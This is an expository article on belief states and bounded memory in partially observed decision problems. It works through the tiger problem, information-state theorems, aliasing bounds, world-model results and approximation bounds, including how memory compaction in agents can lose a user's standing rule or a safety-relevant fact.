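# Belief States and Bounded Memory in Agents That Cannot See the Whole State

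## Partial observation, belief and memory

A belief state gives the probability of each possible state of an agent's surroundings, based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. The idea is used in control theory and artificial intelligence, where an agent is any system that chooses a series of actions, such as a robot, a machine controller or a program that carries out tasks on a computer. Most agents can observe only part of their situation. For example, a robot in an office building may be unable to sense directly which floor it is on, so it has to infer the floor from the corridors it has already passed, and its next move depends on what it remembers of them.

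In theory, the belief state can replace the whole history without loss, but few working systems compute one. Most carry a smaller or cruder memory instead, and training or a summarising step determines what it contains.

### The decision problem

The usual model is the partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from these parts:

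- a set of states *s*, the ways the world can be;
- a set of actions *a*;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- a reward R(s, a), the expected immediate gain or cost of taking *a* in *s*;
- a set of observations *o*;
- observation probabilities O(s′, a, o), the chance of observing *o* after action *a* has led to *s′*.

The last part of the model is a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives *k* steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, which is equivalent to assuming that the run ends at each step with probability 1 − γ.

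"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's observations don't have this property. Two corridors can look identical to a robot but lead to different places, so what it sees next may depend on where it was ten moves ago.

The model has no separate categories for actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that every action does both to some degree. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions loses time, and a robot that drives into a wall learns something about the corridor.

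The history is the full list of observations and actions up to now. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each history, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. The trouble is that the history grows at every step. An agent with finite storage carries a memory state *z* instead and revises it as it goes:

z′ = f(z, a, o)

Here *a* is the action just taken, *o* is the observation that followed, and *f* is the update rule. The policy depends only on *z*, which Sinha and Mahajan (2024) call the "agent state" in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*. Any information *f* discards is lost unless a later observation provides it again. If two histories call for different actions but *f* maps both to the same memory state, the agent must treat them alike and will be wrong in at least one of them, a problem known as aliasing.

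### The belief update

The belief state is one choice of memory state, and its update rule is Bayes' rule. Write b(s) for the present probability of state *s*. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new probability of state *s′* is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the predicted probability of moving to *s′*. It multiplies the old probability of each state the agent might have been in by the chance of moving from there to *s′*, then adds the results. The factor O(s′, a, o) corrects this prediction by raising the probability of states in which the observation was likely and lowering that of the others. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation and serves only to make the new probabilities sum to one.

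Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, and the other three look the same. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a move into the end wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of the three ordinary squares. It moves east and does not see the goal. The prediction step puts a third of the probability on the goal square, the observation removes it, and after rescaling the belief is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the far right, though it has never seen anything that distinguishes that square from the first two.

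Kaelbling and colleagues reject the simpler approach of storing only the most probable state, because the right action can depend on how sure the agent is. A lost robot, for example, should look for a landmark. A single estimate with an error margin is not always enough either. Their office robot might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, and the average of those two locations is a place where it almost certainly is not.

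A belief computed in this way is a sufficient statistic for choosing the best action, meaning that it summarises the history without losing anything needed for that choice. This guarantee requires a correct model of the world. The agent scores an action by its expected reward under the belief, so in effect it is rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state. Kaelbling and colleagues note this oddity and answer that the probabilities are the true ones as long as the agent computes them from a correct model, but this defence fails if the model is wrong.

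### The tiger problem

The standard toy example is also from Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. The agent may also listen, which loses it 1 point and reveals the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens either door, the game places the tiger at random and starts over.

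Listening does not move the tiger, so only the correction step changes the belief. Each sound from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each sound from the right divides them by the same number. A left sound and a right sound therefore cancel, whatever their order, so the belief depends only on the difference between the number of left sounds and the number of right sounds.

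| Lead of left sounds over right sounds | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected payoff of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

After one sound, opening the door on the other side has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two sounds from the same side, the expected reward is positive. Kaelbling and colleagues found that an agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is does best in the long run by listening until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other, then opening the door on the side with fewer sounds.

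Ten sounds can arrive in 1,024 different orders, but the difference between the left and right counts can take only 11 values. Under the optimal rule, the agent opens a door as soon as one side leads by two, so it needs only five memory states: a tie, a lead of one on either side, and a lead of two on either side. The memory update depends on the last action as well as the last observation, because opening a door must reset the count to zero.

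An agent that remembers only the last sound cannot distinguish one sound from the left from two in a row, although it should listen again after one and open the right-hand door after two. If it opens a door as soon as it hears a sound, its average reward is −6.5 each time. The best fixed rule based on the last sound alone is never to open a door, which gives a reward of −1 per step forever. The counting agent hears the same sounds but averages about 1.1 per step. Storing the more probable side instead of the last sound would not help, because that side is the left after either one or two sounds from the left.

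The amount of memory an agent needs depends on the problem in ways that are not obvious beforehand. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the reliability of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the agent had to wait for a lead of five, and so needed a longer count. The payoffs also matter. Waiting for a lead of three is safer than waiting for a lead of two, but the extra listening delays the next round. With only one round and no discounting, waiting for three would be better, earning about 5.2 after penalties for listening, compared with 4.0 for waiting for two. Kaelbling and colleagues add that no one knew of a general limit, based on the problem's size, on how large the best finite controller may have to be.

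### Origins of the idea

The model came out of control theory and operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories, stocks and queues. Accounts differ on who was first. Sawaki and Ichikawa (1978), in *Optimal Control for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes over an Infinite Horizon*, credit the mathematician Eugene Dynkin both with introducing the process and with showing that the state probabilities are a sufficient statistic for the past. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, names Dynkin among the early students of control under incomplete information, but gives the first explicit POMDP to Drake and the proof of sufficiency for a wide class of control problems to Striebel. (Monahan also has the friendliest picture of the subject. An ordinary Markov decision process had long been a frog jumping between lily pads; he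 put the pond in fog.)

Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, worked out the case with a finite number of steps at about the same time as Striebel. According to Sawaki and Ichikawa, his numerical method worked only for two-dimensional problems. The difficulty is that even a world with a few states has a continuum of possible beliefs, so no table can list the best action for each.

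Smallwood and Sondik (1973) got around this in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* by showing that, with finitely many decisions left, the best achievable payoff is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the state probabilities. Take the tiger problem with one decision left, and let *b* be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door is worth 110b − 100, opening the left-hand door is worth 10 − 110b, and listening is worth −1. Each is a straight line in *b*, and the best payoff is the highest of the three, so the agent should listen when *b* is between 0.1 and 0.9 and open a door outside that range. With more decisions left there are more lines, one for each plan worth considering, but still finitely many, so a computer can store them. The best payoff is lowest for middle values of *b*, where the agent is least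 sure, and the gap between that payoff and the payoff at either end is how much the agent would gain from knowing where the tiger is.

### Three forms of bounded memory

These methods assume that the transition and observation probabilities are known. An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't know them, and Sinha and Mahajan give this as a main reason for looking beyond belief states. They add that even when the model is available, tracking a belief takes too much computation for much of the hardware inside robots. Learning agents instead use some other memory state with a different *f*.

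The simplest memory is a window of recent observations and actions. Each update adds the newest item and drops the oldest, regardless of importance. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, call this frame stacking. For example, a tiger agent might keep the last two sounds since the last opening and open a door whenever they agree. This works well if the first two sounds are "right, right". But the agent also opens a door after "left, right, right", when right leads by only one and opening a door loses reward on average. This agent earns about 0.7 per step, much more than the agent that remembers one sound but clearly less than the one that counts. The count is exact and takes up less memory than a long window, but a person or a training process has to discover that the count is what to keep.

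With a recurrent neural network, that discovery has to come from training. The network reads its inputs one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden vector, from each step to the next. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) compares the network's update with the belief update. Both take the previous summary, the last action and the new observation, and return a new summary. Bayes' rule determines the belief update once the model is given, whereas the network's update has parameters that training adjusts until the network predicts future rewards well. The hidden vector could end up holding the tiger count, a rough version of it, or something that works only on the sequences used in training.

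A language model, a network trained to continue text, keeps its working memory in the text itself. When such a model works as an agent, the software around it adds each action and result to a running transcript, which the model uses to choose its next action. In principle, the agent keeps its complete history until the transcript exceeds the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The software then usually performs compaction, replacing older text with a shorter summary or a selection from it. In the notation above, *f* only appends to *z* for hundreds of steps, then rewrites most of it in a single step. A language model often writes the summary, so the update depends on a judgement in prose about what matters instead of Bayes' rule.

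Training or summarising shapes what all of these memories keep. Lambrechts and colleagues found early evidence of this in small test problems. As their networks learned, the hidden vectors came to carry more information about the parts of the belief that mattered for reward and less about the parts that did not. This is efficient, but a memory shaped this way may lose a fact that matters for safety if that fact did not affect reward during training.

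A memory can also drop something that bears on safety. A tiger agent that loses count can listen again, losing one point each time. But a user may tell an agent only once, at the start of a long job, never to delete files without asking. This is a standing rule, an instruction that limits how a task may be done and stays in force until the user withdraws it. If compaction leaves it out, the files and error messages the agent reads afterward may contain nothing that would restore it.

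## Exact results on what a memory must contain

An agent in the tiger problem that keeps only a running count does as well as one that remembers every sound in order. Control theorists have worked out exact conditions under which a memory can discard part of the history in this way without reducing the agent's expected reward. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) states these conditions for any system in which an agent acts, observes and collects rewards, whether or not it has been described in terms of hidden states.

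### Two conditions on a memory

Let *h* be the history and *z* the memory state that the agent computes from it. Then *z* is an information state if two conditions hold for every history and every action *a*:

- Reward condition: the expected next reward given *h* and *a* equals the expected next reward given *z* and *a*.
- Self-prediction condition: each possible next memory state z′ has the same probability given *h* and *a* as it has given *z* and *a*.

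A memory that meets only the reward condition can fail later. Suppose a robot reads a one-digit door code, walks ten steps down a corridor where no action earns a reward, and then has to enter the code. During the walk, a blank memory predicts the reward perfectly because the reward is always zero. But at the door, the robot needs the code in its memory. The full history determines which code that will be, while the blank memory leaves all ten equally likely, so self-prediction fails.

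Self-prediction can be awkward to check directly. Subramanian and colleagues give two stronger conditions that are easier to verify. The agent must be able to compute *z′* from *z*, the action *a* and the new observation alone, and *z* must predict the next observation as well as *h* does. Together these imply self-prediction, because the probability of reaching a given *z′* is then the total probability of the observations that lead to it, which depends only on *z* and *a*.

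The main theorem is that an agent loses nothing by acting on an information state. The proof works backwards from the last step. Let V(h) be the highest total reward an agent can expect from history *h* onward, and Q(h, a) the same quantity if the agent takes action *a* first. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so V is zero for every history and trivially depends only on *z*. Now assume that V depends only on *z* from step t + 1 onward. At step *t*,

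Q(h, a) = E[reward | h, a] + E[V(z′) | h, a]

The reward condition lets us replace *h* with *z* in the first term, and self-prediction lets us do the same in the second. So Q depends only on *z* and *a*, and the action with the highest Q depends only on *z*. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the first. The resulting policy is as good as any other, including those that consult the entire history. Sinha and Mahajan give the version for an endless run, which uses discounting instead of a last step and a single table of values, one for each *z*, instead of a separate table for each step.

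### Why the belief state qualifies

The full history is always an information state, though not a helpful one. The belief state takes slightly more work to verify.

Start with the reward. Given the history, each hidden state *s* has probability b(s), by the definition of a belief. The agent chooses its action from the history, so the choice adds no further evidence about *s*. The expected reward is therefore

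E[reward | h, a] = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

and the history enters this formula only through *b*.

For self-prediction, the agent has to be able to update *b* from the latest action and observation, which is what Bayes' rule does. The belief must also predict the next observation as well as the history does. The probability of observation *o* is the denominator in Bayes' rule, which written out in full is

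Pr(o | h, a) = Σₛ′ O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The right-hand side again contains *b* but not *h*. Both stronger conditions hold, so self-prediction also holds, and the belief is an information state.

This argument holds for any reward function R, so the same belief state works for every reward defined on the model's states and actions, including rewards that nobody had in mind when the agent formed the belief. However, *b* has an entry for every hidden state, even though many of these states may be irrelevant to the task. The guarantee also doesn't extend to variables that the designer left out of the model's states, because the belief has no entries for them.

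### Smaller and different statistics

In the tiger problem, the count difference *d*, left sounds minus right sounds since the last opening, is an information state. It determines the belief and therefore the expected reward of every action. Listening raises or lowers *d* by one, with probabilities that depend only on *d*. When *d* is 1, for instance, the next sound comes from the left with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. Opening a door resets *d* to zero.

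The five-value version of the counter, which stops at a lead of two, does not meet both conditions. If the agent listened again at a lead of two and heard the same side, the counter would stay at two, although opening the right-hand door is worth 9.4 at a lead of three and 6.7 at a lead of two. The five values are still enough for the best policy, because that policy never listens at a lead of two. So the two conditions guarantee optimal action but aren't necessary for it, because they require correct predictions even after actions that a good agent would never take.

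A similar count works for a two-armed bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) notes that an optimal player only has to remember the number of successes and failures on each lever. After 20 pulls there are about 1.1 trillion possible histories but only 1,771 possible sets of counts. Sinha and Mahajan give a fixed window of recent observations as an example of a memory that doesn't generally qualify, because observations that have dropped out of the window may still bear on the hidden state.

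In linear-Gaussian control the saving is greater still, since the hidden state can take infinitely many values. Take a cart on a track. Each move shifts its position *x* by the chosen amount *a* plus random noise, and a sensor then reports a reading *y*, the new position plus more noise. Let both kinds of noise follow a bell curve with variance 1. If the agent's belief about the position starts as a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *v*, it remains one, and the update is

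v′ = (v + 1) / (v + 2)

m′ = m + a + v′ × (y − m − a)

The agent predicts that the cart is at *m* + *a*, then moves its estimate part of the way toward the reading. Starting from *v* = 1, the variance falls to 0.667, 0.625 and 0.619 and settles at about 0.618. It doesn't depend on the sensor readings, so the agent could compute it before it started. If the penalty at each step is the squared distance from the centre of the track, its expected value is *m*² + *v*. The mean and variance thus replace a whole curve. With several coordinates, the mean becomes a list and the variance becomes a covariance matrix, which records how the errors in the coordinates vary together. A belief split between two places, like the office robot's, doesn't fit this form.

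An agent can track the probabilities of future observations instead of hidden states. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, does this with predictive states, an idea he traces to work by Littman and others in 2001. A test is a sequence of actions together with an event in the observations that follow, such as "listen, and hear the tiger on the left". A predictive state is a list of the probabilities that such tests succeed. In the tiger problem, one test is enough. If *p* is the probability that the next sound comes from the left, then p = 0.15 + 0.7b, where *b* is the belief that the tiger is on the left. After a left sound, *p* becomes (p − 0.1275)/p, and after a right sound it becomes 0.1275/(1 − p). Starting from 0.5, one left sound gives 0.745, the same figure the count gave. An agent could run this update without any concept of a tiger. This is useful in practice because,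 as Subramanian and colleagues point out, a learner can build such a representation from observed data without first knowing the hidden states.

The success probability of any test is the average of its success probabilities in each hidden state, weighted by the belief. A list of suitably chosen tests therefore never has to be longer than the number of hidden states, and it can be shorter if some states behave alike.

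Computational mechanics, a theory of random processes that grew out of physics, defines much the same object by grouping histories. Two histories belong to the same causal state if every possible future has the same probability after either one. For an agent, these probabilities must match under every sequence of actions it might take. No coarser grouping of histories can predict all futures as well. In the tiger problem, two histories share a causal state exactly when they have the same count difference. Since the difference has no upper limit, the problem has infinitely many causal states, even though it has only two hidden states.

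A belief can also distinguish between histories that share a causal state. Suppose a robot enters the east wing of a building after seeing a red sign and the west wing after seeing a blue one, and the wings are exact copies. The robot's belief records which wing it is in, but no later observation depends on this, so the two histories share a causal state. Several quite different memories can therefore be *information states* for the same problem. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) makes the same point about a closely related definition, under which a sufficient compressed state need not be unique or the smallest possible.

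### Sufficiency depends on the reward

The two wings stop being interchangeable if the robot receives more reward in one of them. Unless the robot can observe its reward, its causal state is still the same in both wings, so that state no longer predicts the reward. *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, 2024) makes the dependence on reward explicit by defining when a memory is an information state "for (P, r)", meaning for particular transition probabilities P and a particular reward r.

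Changing how an agent weighs outcomes has a similar effect. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) develops a parallel theory, with information states that don't involve probabilities, for agents that guard against the worst possible outcome instead of maximising the average. Such an agent would not need a count in the tiger problem, because any sound may be misleading, and the worst result of opening a door is therefore a loss of 100 however many sounds it has heard.

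Subramanian and colleagues describe a simple world in which the agent sees a state with two parts. The parts evolve independently once the action is fixed, and the reward depends on only one of them. A memory that keeps only that part is an information state. It meets both conditions because it is enough to predict the reward and its own next value, even though it can't be used to predict the other part.

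In an extension of the tiger problem, the doors swing outward, so opening one strikes anyone standing in the corridor. At the start of each episode, a camera shows the agent whether a person is there, and no later observation repeats this information. A person is present in 30% of episodes, regardless of where the tiger is, and stays until the end. The reward is the same as before and does not depend on the person. The episode ends when the agent opens a door.

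The count difference is still an information state. The reward depends on the tiger and the action, and the next sound depends on the tiger, so knowing about the person improves neither prediction. By the theorem, an agent that remembers only the count difference earns as much as any agent can. With a single round and no discounting, it should wait for a lead of three, which earns about 5.2 per episode. A lead of three always comes eventually, so the agent opens a door in every episode. In 30% of episodes it opens that door on a person, because it discarded what it had observed about the person and its reward includes no penalty for this outcome.

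*Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* proves that compressing a history can never increase the information it carries about a fixed quantity. In this example, the history carries 0.88 bits about the person, the full entropy of an event with a 30% chance, and the count carries none. A full belief state over both the tiger and the person would have kept this information, because Bayes' rule would hold the probability of a person at 0 or 1 until the end. In practice, this is how a memory that works for every reward on the states differs from one that works for a single reward.

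Adding a penalty for opening a door on a person changes what the agent has to remember, but only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the agent may also walk away, which ends the episode with no gain or loss. The best an agent can do with each memory is then as follows.

| Penalty for opening a door on a person | Average reward, count only | Average reward, count and person | Doors opened on a person, count only | Doors opened on a person, count and person |
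|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 30% of episodes | 30% of episodes |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 30% | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |

Remembering the person changes the best action only when the penalty exceeds 5.2, the value of the round. With a penalty of 4, an agent that remembers the person still opens the door, so it gains nothing from remembering. With a penalty of 50, an agent that doesn't remember the person avoids harm by never playing, so it forgoes every reward it could safely have earned in the other 70% of episodes.

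### The cost of merging two histories

These losses follow from a short calculation about aliasing. Suppose two histories lead to the same memory state *z*. Among the occasions on which the agent is in *z*, a share *w* followed one history, which calls for action L, and the remaining 1 − w followed the other, which calls for action R. The policy sees only *z*, so it picks L with some probability *q* in both cases. Its chance of error is

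w(1 − q) + (1 − w)q

This is a straight line in *q*, so its minimum is at *q* = 0 or *q* = 1. The error is *w* at one end and 1 − *w* at the other. Every policy that acts on *z* therefore errs with probability at least min(*w*, 1 − *w*), and neither better planning nor randomising can lower that bound. If the two histories are equally common, the agent is wrong at least half the time.

One mistake can be worse than the other. If the wrong action loses C after the history with share *w* and D after the other, then by the same argument the average loss is at least min(wC, (1 − w)D). With a penalty of 10 in the corridor example, opening on a person is about 4.8 worse than walking away, and walking away from an empty corridor loses about 5.2. The bound is the smaller of 0.3 × 4.8 and 0.7 × 5.2, or about 1.45. Before rounding, this equals the gap between 3.6 and 2.2 in the table.

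Nayebi proves a version of this bound for agents that face many different tests. The agent bets on whether each test will succeed, and its regret is the shortfall from the best possible chance of winning, divided by that chance. Take two histories that end in the same observation but give a test success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that merges them must bet on success with the same probability after both, so it wins half of its bets on average, whatever that probability is. An agent that told them apart could win 90%, so the regret from merging them is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. If a tenth of all sampled combinations of histories and tests are like this, the agent's average regret is at least about 4.4%. For a margin *m*, where one probability is at least 0.5 + *m* and the other at most 0.5 − *m*, the factor 0.44 becomes 2*m*/(1 + 2*m*).

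The bounds apply to a single decision, and an agent that can try again may escape them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes a world with two identical-looking states that require different actions to reach the goal. An agent with no memory and a fixed response to that observation never reaches the goal, but one that acts at random eventually does with probability 1. Randomness is a fair substitute for memory here because a wrong move only delays the agent. It is not when a wrong move could hurt someone, such as opening a door on a person.

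### What competence proves about the contents of a memory

As Nayebi points out, the classical results show that an agent can act optimally by tracking a belief state, but not that it must track one to act well. The five-value tiger counter suggests that an agent may need to store less than a full belief state.

The best-known argument that a competent agent needs an internal model concerns a model of the world's rules rather than its present state. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences. They assume that the world has finitely many states, every state can be reached from every other, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent sees the full state. The agent's policy is deterministic. For every goal with up to *n* successive subgoals,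 the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

From such an agent's choices alone, an outsider can work out the transition probabilities. To find the probability P that action *a* in state *s* leads to s′, the outsider offers a goal with two ways to succeed. The agent can begin with one action, which commits it to seeing s′ follow at most *k* times in a fixed number of tries, or with another, which commits it to seeing s′ more than *k* times. A competent agent begins with the action whose outcome is more probable. The outsider then raises *k* step by step and watches where the choice flips. If it flips near 60 out of 100 tries, P is about 0.6. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate of this kind is at most

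√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent with goals of up to 201 subgoals, this bound puts the estimate of a transition probability of 0.5 within 0.05 of the true value. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound is about 0.01, as large as the probability itself. A highly competent agent may therefore know almost nothing about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model. They construct one that acts optimally but whose choices reveal nothing useful about the transition probabilities.

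Competence on every goal is a demanding assumption, and Richens and colleagues tested what happens without it. In a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, their trained agents failed completely on some goals, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error. This error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals. The theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses it to plan, and they leave open what an agent with partial observation would have to learn.

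Cifuentes extended the theorem to random policies and to partial observation. For random policies, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin at every either-or goal would succeed at least half as often as the best agent and reveal nothing. The error bound is also somewhat looser. With δ at 0.2 and goals of up to 401 subgoals, it is about 0.06 for an even-chance transition, compared with 0.04 for an agent without randomness. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents without randomness, goals that offer just two alternative sequences are enough, which is a weaker requirement than the original theorem's. The error then shrinks faster, in proportion to log n/n.

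The extension to partial observation holds even in a world where all states look alike. An agent there can never find out where it is, yet the theorem implies that its policy encodes the transition probabilities P. Cifuentes explains that after its first action, the agent can wander at random. In a finite world where every state is reachable, it will eventually take action *a* in state *s* as many times as the goal requires, whether or not it notices. Its chance of success therefore depends only on the first action, and choosing that action well requires knowing P.

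Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends on how he set up the problem. He defines goals in terms of the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If goals were defined in terms of observations, an agent in the world where everything looks alike could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, because wandering would no longer be optimal.

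The example nearly refutes the claim that a competent agent's memory must track the world's present state. An agent can perform perfectly on the goals in the proof while its memory records only which goal it has and whether the first move is over. Its memory contains nothing about the world's present state, so competence at these goals is evidence only that its policy contains the rules of the world.

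Stronger conclusions about memory need tasks in which the right action depends on what happened earlier. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that faces one of several hidden versions of a world and has to infer which from experience. If two versions share a state that every near-optimal policy is likely to reach, and no action there is good in both, then an agent that is close enough to optimal in both versions must arrive at that state with a different distribution of memory states in each.

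Their bound gives the minimum difference between the agent's memory distributions in the two versions. Let ρ be the minimum probability of reaching the shared state, *t* the step at which the agent reaches it, *g* the value lost by a wrong action there, and ε the agent's shortfall from the optimum. For each version, define η = ε/(ργᵗg), where γ is the discount factor. The total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 1 minus the sum of the two η values. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With ρ = 1, γ = 0.95, *g* = 10 and ε = 1, reaching the state at step 10 in both versions gives a distance of at least about 0.67. Someone who saw only the agent's memory could tell the versions apart about 83% of the time.

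If the agent reaches the same state at step 50, the bound drops to zero. By then, discounting has reduced the loss from a wrong action to about 0.8 points, so an agent can forget which version it is in and still come within 1 point of the optimum. A high score is therefore weakest as evidence that an agent remembers facts that matter only late in a task. Yamin and colleagues add that separate memories don't amount to a model of the world. To recover the transition probabilities from memory, they must also assume that the memory predicts the values of additional goals that they design to test one-step predictions.

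A bet on whether a test will succeed shows only whether the test's probability is above or below one half, so even perfect bets can leave much of an agent's knowledge hidden. Nayebi constructs two worlds in which the same history gives some tests different probabilities, yet the best bet on every test is the same in both. To learn the probability itself, the examiner must offer the agent a choice between betting on the test and entering a lottery with known odds, then repeat the offer at different odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that always chooses correctly, the typical error is at most 0.05.

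These results apply only to the tasks on which someone has measured the agent. An agent that always finds the tiger may or may not remember the person in the corridor, and no number of further rounds under the original reward would show which. To find out, an examiner would have to make the agent's reward depend on whether someone is in the corridor, for example by offering a bet on whether it is empty.

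## Approximation results for memories that are too small

An agent that acts on an information state loses no reward, but few agents have the resources to use one. Finding the best policy from exact beliefs is too hard in general, and a fixed-size memory usually meets the conditions for an information state only approximately. Researchers have therefore tried to work out how much reward an agent can lose by using such a memory.

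### The difficulty of exact planning

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any policy for a given POMDP keeps the expected total cost within a given limit over a given number of steps, where that number is no larger than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the calculation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and hardly any computer scientists expect a polynomial-time method for them.

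Partial observation makes the problem hard. If the agent sees the full state, an ordinary computer can find the best policy in polynomial time. If the agent sees nothing, a plan is a single list of actions, so the problem is NP-complete, which most researchers believe is easier than PSPACE-complete. With partial observation, a plan has to include a response to every history that might arise.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, an agent limited to polynomial memory and polynomial computing time per step cannot carry out the best policy for every problem of this kind, even if its designer can compute for as long as they like beforehand. Such an agent would therefore have to use an approximation for some problems.

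If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether some plan reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold, or whether some policy's discounted reward exceeds a given threshold. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved both results in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*.

Discounting makes an approximate answer computable, because rewards far in the future hardly count. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards after step 917 add less than 0.01 to the total, so a planner can stop there. It must still solve a 917-step problem of the kind that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed to be hard.

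These are worst-case results. The tiger problem is easy, and so are many practical problems with helpful structure. But any method guaranteed to find a good policy with a reasonable amount of computation has to assume something about the problem or accept a suboptimal policy.

### Approximate information states

Subramanian and colleagues relaxed the two exact conditions on a memory by allowing an error in each. The agent has a model that predicts the next reward and the next memory state from its present memory state *z* and an action *a*. The model makes *z* an approximate information state if, for every history *h* and every action:

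- Reward error: the model's expected reward differs from the true expected reward given *h* and *a* by at most ε.
- Prediction error: the model's distribution over the next memory state differs from the true one given *h* and *a* by at most δ.

Sinha and Mahajan present the definition for several distances between two distributions. The simplest is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

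The agent then plans as if its model were exact. Let *D* be the difference between the highest and lowest values that the model assigns to any memory state. Subramanian and colleagues prove a bound which, for total variation, says that the agent loses at most

2(ε + γδD) / (1 − γ)

compared with the best policy that uses the whole history. The derivation is short. At each step, the model misjudges the reward by at most ε and the value of what follows by at most δD. These errors recur at every later step, and with discounting they add up to at most (ε + γδD)/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 arises because the agent may undervalue the best policy by this amount and overvalue its own by the same amount.

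Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and both errors are 0.01. Then *D* can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), and the bound works out as follows.

| Discount factor γ | Most that any policy can earn | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 |

At 0.99, the bound permits a loss twice as large as the total available reward, so it guarantees nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 10% of that total, both errors would have to be below 0.0005.

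Part of this looseness reflects a real danger. Suppose an agent can run a machine fast, for 1 point per step, or slowly, for 0.99. Running it fast has a 1% chance per step of breaking it permanently, after which the agent earns nothing, but the agent's model leaves out this risk. The model's prediction error is only 0.01, yet the agent runs the machine fast and earns about 50 points on average, when running it slowly would have earned 99.

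In other cases, the bound is far too pessimistic. The five-value tiger counter gives the same reward prediction for a lead of two as for a lead of ten. If the model uses the figures for a lead of two, its reward error is about 3.3. At a discount of 0.99, this error alone pushes the bound above 660, but an agent using the counter can still follow the best policy, so the true loss is zero. The definition, like the exact conditions, covers even histories that a good agent never produces.

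### Filter stability

Another approach is to ask when old observations stop mattering. Suppose two observers start with different beliefs, one of them correct, and update by Bayes' rule on the same actions and observations. The belief update, called the filter, is stable if the expected distance between their beliefs shrinks to zero as observations arrive.

The expectation matters because a single observation can widen the gap between the observers' beliefs. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses a test world with two hidden states. At each step the state switches with probability 0.05, and a probe reports the new state correctly with probability 0.975. Suppose one observer gives the first state a probability of 1% and the other gives it 10%. If the next probe reports the first state, their beliefs rise to about 71% and 86%,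 so the gap grows from 9 points to 15. If it reports the second state, the gap falls to about 0.3 points. When the 10% belief is correct, the second report is much more likely, and the expected gap is only 2.7 points.

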